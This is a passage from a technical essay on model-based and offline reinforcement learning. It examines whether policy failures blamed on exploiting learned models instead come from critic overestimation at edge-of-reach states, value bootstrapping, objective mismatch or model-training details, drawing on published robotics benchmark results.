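Correcting a simulator is also slow, because each real test requires training another policy and gives little information beyond that policy's return. When a learned model goes wrong, a 500-step recording provides 500 examples of what it should have predicted. A designer can also use such recordings to fit a simulator's settings, but only the settings it already has.

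A simulator can be useful even if nobody corrects it. In *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2024), Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues studied cases in which the best policy in simulation fails in the real world. They trained policies to explore in the simulator, then used them to collect experience in the real environment, from which a separate learner learned how to act. For a class of problems with a simple underlying structure, they proved that this approach can require exponentially fewer real trials than either transferring the simulator's best policy or learning without a simulator. The approach also helped in experiments on a physical robot.

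Suppose a robot has to make ten correct left-or-right turns to reach a room with four doors, one of which hides a reward. The simulator has the turns right but puts the reward behind the wrong door, so the policy that is best in simulation fails every time in the real environment. A robot that turns at random reaches the room about once in 1,000 attempts. A robot that learned in simulation to reach the room and try a different door each time finds the reward in at most four attempts. The simulator's error does little harm here because the robot tries other doors instead of relying on the one that was right in simulation.

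### Learned against written, or corrected against uncorrected

Whether the model or simulator is corrected seems to matter more than whether it was written by hand or fitted to data. An exploit keeps earning reward in a frozen video model, just as it does in an unpatched physics engine. Experience in the target environment helped with both learned models and simulators. *WoVR* used it to retrain the model, and Muratore and colleagues used it to change the simulator's settings.

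Whether a simulator is learned or written by hand still affects how it is corrected. A programmer has to understand a bug to fix it, but a learned model can learn from a recording of a failure before anybody understands it, which is a large advantage when the fault is as strange as a teleporting box.

Fresh experience in the target environment is neither necessary for a good policy nor enough to guarantee one. On PushT and Wall, training on the planner's own failures changed nothing, while adversarial training helped a lot without any new experience. In *WoVR*, frozen video models produced most of the gains.

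A cleaner test would train the same learner in a learned model and a hand-written simulator of the same task, then correct each using the same number of real attempts. It should also count the new exploits after every round. The seven rounds on the humanoid could mean that the optimizer was running out of flaws to exploit, or only that the researchers stopped once the robot could lift the box.

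## Whether model exploitation explains the failures blamed on it

A policy that fails because it exploits a learned model's errors should succeed once the model has no errors. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* by replacing the learned model with the simulator itself. They used nine datasets recorded from simulated robots, and the score collapsed on five of them.

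The methods in question all learn offline, from fixed recordings. Each fits a model to the recordings, then trains a policy and a critic on short rollouts. A rollout starts at a recorded state and follows the current policy in the model for k steps, where k is often 5 or fewer. This procedure fails without further correction. Developers blamed model exploitation for the failure, so they subtracted a penalty from the reward wherever the model was uncertain.

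On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and an expert scores 100, the best of these methods, MOBILE, scored between 88 and 115 on three sets of recordings from Walker2d, a two-legged robot. With the true dynamics, it scored less than 8 on all three. On two of the three sets from Hopper, a one-legged robot, its score fell from 107 to 17 and from 113 to 6.

A perfect model has no uncertainty, so the penalties in all these methods drop to zero. The test shows that the underlying procedure can fail in a model with no errors to exploit. It doesn't show that a better model does harm, because it removed the penalties along with the model's errors.

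### Values that nothing corrects

Sims and colleagues trace the failure to how the critic learns. Let Q(s, a) be the critic's estimate of the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy π afterwards. After a step that earns reward r and leads to state s′, the critic makes the update

Q(s, a) ← r + γ Q(s′, π(s′)).

The right-hand side is the *target*. It contains another of the critic's own estimates, and training one estimate on another is called *bootstrapping*. The update changes the value at s but only reads the value at s′.

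Imagine a flat path on which no step earns any reward, so the true value of every position is 0. The recordings cover positions 0 to 3, rollouts last two steps, and the model is perfect. The rollout that gets furthest goes 3 → 4 → 5 and stops:

| Step | Value updated | Value used in the target |
|---|---|---|
| 3 → 4 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
| 4 → 5 | Position 4 | Position 5 |
| None, because the rollout has ended | Position 5 is never updated | |

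Position 5 is an *edge-of-reach* state, meaning that some policy can reach it on the last step of a rollout but no policy can reach it earlier. Position 4 isn't one, because although some rollouts end there, others pass through it and update its value.

Suppose the critic happens to start with a value of 10 for position 5, and γ = 0.9. The updates then give a value of 9 to stepping right from position 4, 8.1 from position 3, and so on down to 5.9 from position 0. The policy learns to walk right from everywhere, towards a reward that doesn't exist. If the critic had started at −10, the policy would have avoided position 5, and the error would have done no harm. Choosing the action with the highest value therefore spreads overestimates to other positions, but not underestimates.

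With a lookup table, the error would stop at 10. A neural network generalizes between neighbouring positions, so raising the value at position 4 can also raise the value at position 5. If the network always sets the value at position 5 to 20% above the value at position 4, each round of updates multiplies both by 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08. The value at position 5 passes 10 billion after about 270 rounds.

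Sims and colleagues saw this kind of growth in a simple two-dimensional world with known dynamics, where they replaced 30-step episodes with 10-step rollouts. Performance improved at first. The policy then began to head toward places it had never visited, and after about 160 passes of training it reached edge-of-reach states and performance collapsed. The policy succeeded when they supplied the correct values at only those states, which were 0.4% of the states in training. This is strong evidence about the cause because they changed only the suspected fault.

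### Checking the rewards

The experiments with true dynamics don't prove that the same fault operates when the model is learned. For that, it helps to separate three quantities: C, the critic's estimate of a policy's return, M, the return the policy would really get in the model, and T, its return in the target environment. The critic's error is then

C − T = (C − M) + (M − T).

Model exploitation inflates M − T, while edge-of-reach states inflate C − M.

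During training on a learned model of Walker2d with no penalty, the critic's value estimates grew beyond 10¹⁰. With γ = 0.99, a constant reward is worth 100 times as much over an endless episode, so estimates that large would be correct only if rewards were about 10⁸ per step. The rewards that Sims and colleagues sampled from the model stayed below 10. On the three datasets they checked, rewards averaged 4.89, 2.37 and 3.96 under the model and 5.01, 2.44 and 3.96 under the true dynamics.

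If no step gives a reward above 10, M can't exceed 1,000, whatever mistakes the model makes about where the robot goes. Practically all of the critic's error was therefore in C − M. Model exploitation can't explain that error, because the critic was wrong about the model itself.

### Taking the lowest of several estimates

The remedy that Sims and colleagues propose, Reach-Aware Value Learning (RAVL), trains N critics, usually ten, and uses the lowest of their estimates in every target:

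Qⁿ(s, a) ← r + γ min Qⁱ(s′, π(s′)), with the minimum over i = 1, …, N.

Where the critics have had plenty of training, their estimates are similar, so taking the minimum changes little. At an edge-of-reach state, their estimates are unreliable and can differ widely. If three critics value position 5 at 10, 3 and −4, the target uses −4, and training does not push the policy towards that position. An extra training term keeps the critics from becoming too similar.

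| Recordings | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| Half-cheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| Half-cheetah, medium and expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| Hopper, medium and expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
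| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d, medium and expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |
| Average | 96.7 | 38.5 | 93.8 | 96.0 |

RAVL has no penalty for model uncertainty, so comparing its scores under the learned model and the true dynamics gives a rough estimate of how much model errors hurt performance once the critic's overestimation is controlled. Replacing the learned model with the true dynamics raised the average score by only about 2 points. Sims and colleagues also retuned one of RAVL's settings for the true dynamics, so this difference doesn't exactly measure the effect of model errors.

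The paper also argues that the older penalties worked by accident, because the model tends to be uncertain in the same places where the critics disagree. The evidence for this is weaker. The correlation between one method's penalty and the critics' disagreement was 0.49, 0.43 and 0.27 on three datasets, so the penalties probably had other effects as well.

Model error may matter more outside these benchmarks, for which Sims and colleagues acknowledge that models are highly accurate. In tests where the learner saw only camera images, they got better results by keeping an uncertainty penalty alongside RAVL's several critics.

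Their diagnosis applies to offline learners that combine short rollouts with a critic, but not to planners that score each plan from start to finish. The two-room planner had no critic, so C − M can't have contributed to its failures. It also can't explain the vanishing fireballs in Doom, where the evolutionary search used scores from whole games.

### Why longer rollouts can help

Designers usually shorten rollouts to keep model errors from building up. If the critic is the weaker component, that is the wrong direction. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, point out that updates along a rollout of H steps amount to a target of

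r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᴴ⁻¹ r_H + γᴴ Q(final state),

where the rewards come from the model and only the last term comes from the critic. With γ = 0.99, the critic's guess has a weight of 0.95 after 5 steps, 0.53 after 64 and 0.006 after 512.

The NEUBAY method routinely uses rollouts of 64 to 512 steps without penalizing uncertainty. Across 33 datasets, it did about as well as the leading methods that do penalize uncertainty, while versions with short rollouts failed because of severe overestimation. If model exploitation had been the main problem, longer exposure to the model should have made the results worse. However, NEUBAY does limit that exposure by ending a rollout when several copies of the model disagree too much.

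*Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) describes how short rollouts accumulate bootstrapping errors while long ones accumulate model errors. A designer who blames the model for a failure caused by bootstrapping may therefore shorten the rollouts and make the failure worse.

### Learners with no model to exploit

Most model-free learners can have a problem similar to model exploitation, even though they have no model, because they train a policy to maximize the estimates of a critic, which is also learned.

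Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, analysed the problem in Q-learning, a model-free method with the update

Q(s, a) ← r + γ max Q(s′, a′), with the maximum over the actions a′.

Suppose that n actions in state s′ are equally good and that the critic's errors are independent and spread evenly between −ε and ε. The errors average zero, but the maximum picks out the most flattering one, as in the optimizer's curse. On average it is too high by

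c = ε (n − 1)/(n + 1).

With five actions and ε = 0.1, c is about 0.067. A single overestimate of that size would be harmless, but bootstrapping carries it into other value estimates. If every step adds the same overestimate, the total converges to γc/(1 − γ), which is 6.6 for γ = 0.99.

An overestimate that was the same everywhere wouldn't change which action looks best, but Thrun and Schwartz show how overestimation can change the choice in a task where the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal. The final step to the goal is worth 1, and the step before it is worth γ. A learner that overestimates by c values the earlier step at γ(1 + c), which is more than 1 whenever γ > 1/(1 + c). Being further from the goal then looks better than being next to it. With c = 0.067, they expect learning to fail for any γ above about 0.94. Longer paths require more accuracy, and for a path of 60 steps with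 five actions, ε has to be below 0.0094.

One test of the idea used a simulated robot that had to steer around an obstacle. The best learner failed completely at γ = 0.98. In one variant, the learned values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although no true value could exceed 1.

Later work found the same bias in other settings. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) shows that estimation errors from any source can push value estimates upwards. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018) proves, under some basic assumptions, that training a policy by following the critic's gradient also produces overestimates, even though this method never compares a list of actions.

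### Actions that nobody recorded

Overestimation is worse when a model-free learner has only fixed recordings. The critic's update uses the estimated value of the action the current policy would take next, which the recordings may not contain. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) calls the resulting mistake *extrapolation error* and states that the estimate can be arbitrarily bad without enough similar data. Training doesn't fix this because the learner never directly minimizes its errors on actions outside the recordings, as *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (2019) notes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same account.

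*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) reports an experiment that trained a critic only on recorded actions, then trained a policy to maximize the critic's values. The recorded actions averaged 60% to 80% of the maximum size, while the policy's actions were almost always at the maximum. The two-room planner's failing plans also used actions that were too large, although that planner searched a dynamics model and this policy had none.

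The cases differ in what the optimizer maximizes and in which data are missing:

| Optimizer | Learned estimate it maximizes | What the data lack | What would correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner with a learned model | The predicted outcome of a plan | Outcomes of unfamiliar actions, or correct records of familiar ones | Executing the plan and refitting the model on accurate records |
| Model-free learner with fixed recordings | The critic's value for an action | Actions that nobody tried in that state | Trying the action |
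| Policy trained on short rollouts | The critic's value for a final state | Any step taken from that state | Continuing the rollout |

In all of these failures, the optimizer maximizes a learned estimate where the data don't support it. This claim is narrower than the claim that every optimizer exploits its feedback source, and it has better evidence. It also explains why the distinction between planners and model-free learners predicts so little, since either can have a learned estimate with gaps in its data.

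*Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) points out that online trials can correct such overestimates. But a trial corrects the value of the action the learner tried, and a critic that generalizes badly can produce new overestimates elsewhere. The robots in Thrun and Schwartz's experiment practised for up to 300 episodes, and some still failed.

### A model that is accurate in the wrong places

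A planner that has no critic and fails because of its model may not be exploiting the model. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) point out in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that designers train a model to predict the next state well on average, but then use it to find actions with a high reward.

A model can predict accurately on average and still work badly for control. Suppose a robot's route passes through 10 of 1,000 test states. One model has an error of 0.1 in every state. Another has no error in 990 states and an error of 10 in each of the 10 on the route. Both have an average error of 0.1, but only the first is useful for steering the robot.

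Lambert and colleagues compared prediction accuracy with reward for 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 models of Half-cheetah. When they measured accuracy on an expert's recordings, more accurate models tended to earn more reward. When they measured it on data covering the whole range of states, accuracy had no clear relation to reward. They then searched for changes to the last layer of one cart-and-pole model, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward without making the model's predictions less accurate. The average reward fell from 176 to 98, while the measured accuracy improved slightly.

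Lambert and colleagues deliberately searched for a damaged model that kept a good accuracy score but controlled poorly, and they found one. This shows that a good accuracy score doesn't guarantee good control, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a model. They also tried giving more weight to data near an expert's path. This helped when data were scarce, but it requires knowing a good path in advance, and models trained only on points very close to that path did worse.

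Objective mismatch and exploitation can occur together, since the planner that used the damaged model was optimizing against a wrong model. A pessimistic error, like the imaginary pit that would keep the walker off the summit, produces mismatch without exploitation. A low reward fits either explanation, but the predicted return can distinguish them, because exploitation requires that the prediction for the chosen plan is too high and that search has raised it.

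### The same physics engine, different results

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024), in *Stealing That Free Lunch*, found a failure in which most of the errors had the opposite sign to those exploitation requires. They studied MBPO, Janner and colleagues' method of short rollouts from real states. It trains SAC, a model-free learner, on a mixture of real and model-generated steps, with up to 95% of each batch coming from the model. Removing the generated steps leaves plain SAC, so comparing the two isolates the effect of those steps unusually well.

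MBPO matched or beat SAC on six tasks from OpenAI Gym, a standard benchmark suite. On the DeepMind Control Suite, which has similar robots and the same physics engine, MBPO generally did worse than SAC, and on six of 15 tasks it never did better than a random policy. ALM, another method that trains on generated data, showed the same gap between the suites.

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil then replaced the learned model with the simulator, as Sims and colleagues had done, but their learner also kept gathering real experience. MBPO now learned some tasks on which it had previously learned nothing, so errors in the model were part of the problem. But even with perfect predictions, MBPO didn't consistently beat SAC on four of the six tasks. They kept rollouts to a single step, so errors couldn't have built up over many steps.

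The critic's values were mostly far too low, although they were too high on tasks with a four-legged robot. A learner rarely corrects underestimates, because it avoids actions that look bad.

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil first concluded that current techniques couldn't close the gap. A year later, their paper *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (2025) traced most of the gap to two details of how MBPO trains its model.

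One problem is that a single network predicts both the robot's next state and the reward, which can have very different scales. Suppose state changes are typically about 10 and rewards about 0.1. With a squared-error loss, a 10% error adds 1 to the loss for the state but only 0.0001 for the reward, so training does very little to correct reward errors. On a task in which a humanoid has to stand up, the model predicted rewards close to zero although the real ones were much higher. Because model-generated steps dominate the training data, the critic learned to assign almost no value to anything the robot did.

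The other detail is that the network predicts the change in state instead of the next state, which made its predictions much less certain on the humanoid task. Putting all the targets on the same scale and predicting the next state directly let MBPO beat SAC on five of the seven tasks now counted as failures, without losing its good results in Gym. On the humanoid task, neither change was enough by itself.

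These errors in a learned model ruined the policy, but they made good behaviour look worthless, so the policy had nothing attractive to exploit. The difference between the suites supports the view that the learning setup matters, since both used the same optimizer and physics engine. But the robots' joints, the rewards, the rules for ending an episode and the time step sizes all differed, so we can't identify a single cause by comparing the suites. The repairs are better evidence because they changed only how the model learned.

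### What an experiment has to hold fixed

To show that a failure is model exploitation, an experiment has to vary the model's errors and keep the rest of the system the same, including the optimizer, its search effort, the rollout length, the starting states, the reward and any penalty for uncertainty. If the penalty disappears along with the errors, either change could explain the result. The experiment can avoid this by running both the learned model and the true dynamics without a penalty, or by computing the penalty from the learned model in both cases.

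If the failure persists under the true dynamics, something other than model error is enough to cause it. If the failure disappears, model error was necessary, but it could have been a pessimistic error or ordinary inaccuracy rather than an exploited error. To tell these apart, the experimenter has to track C, M and T separately while the optimizer runs. As in the comparison of physics engines, a rise in M while T falls points to exploitation, and a gap between M and T from the start points to ordinary inaccuracy. A rise in C alone points to the critic.

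Measuring M for a learner that uses short rollouts requires running its policy in the model for a whole episode, which adds compounding error. Running a second policy for the same number of steps, one that wasn't trained on that model, would show how much of the gap comes from length alone.

Tian and colleagues' repair of the Wall model comes close to this standard, because they changed only the model and had no critic that could confound the result. They also tracked both the predicted and true cost during the search.
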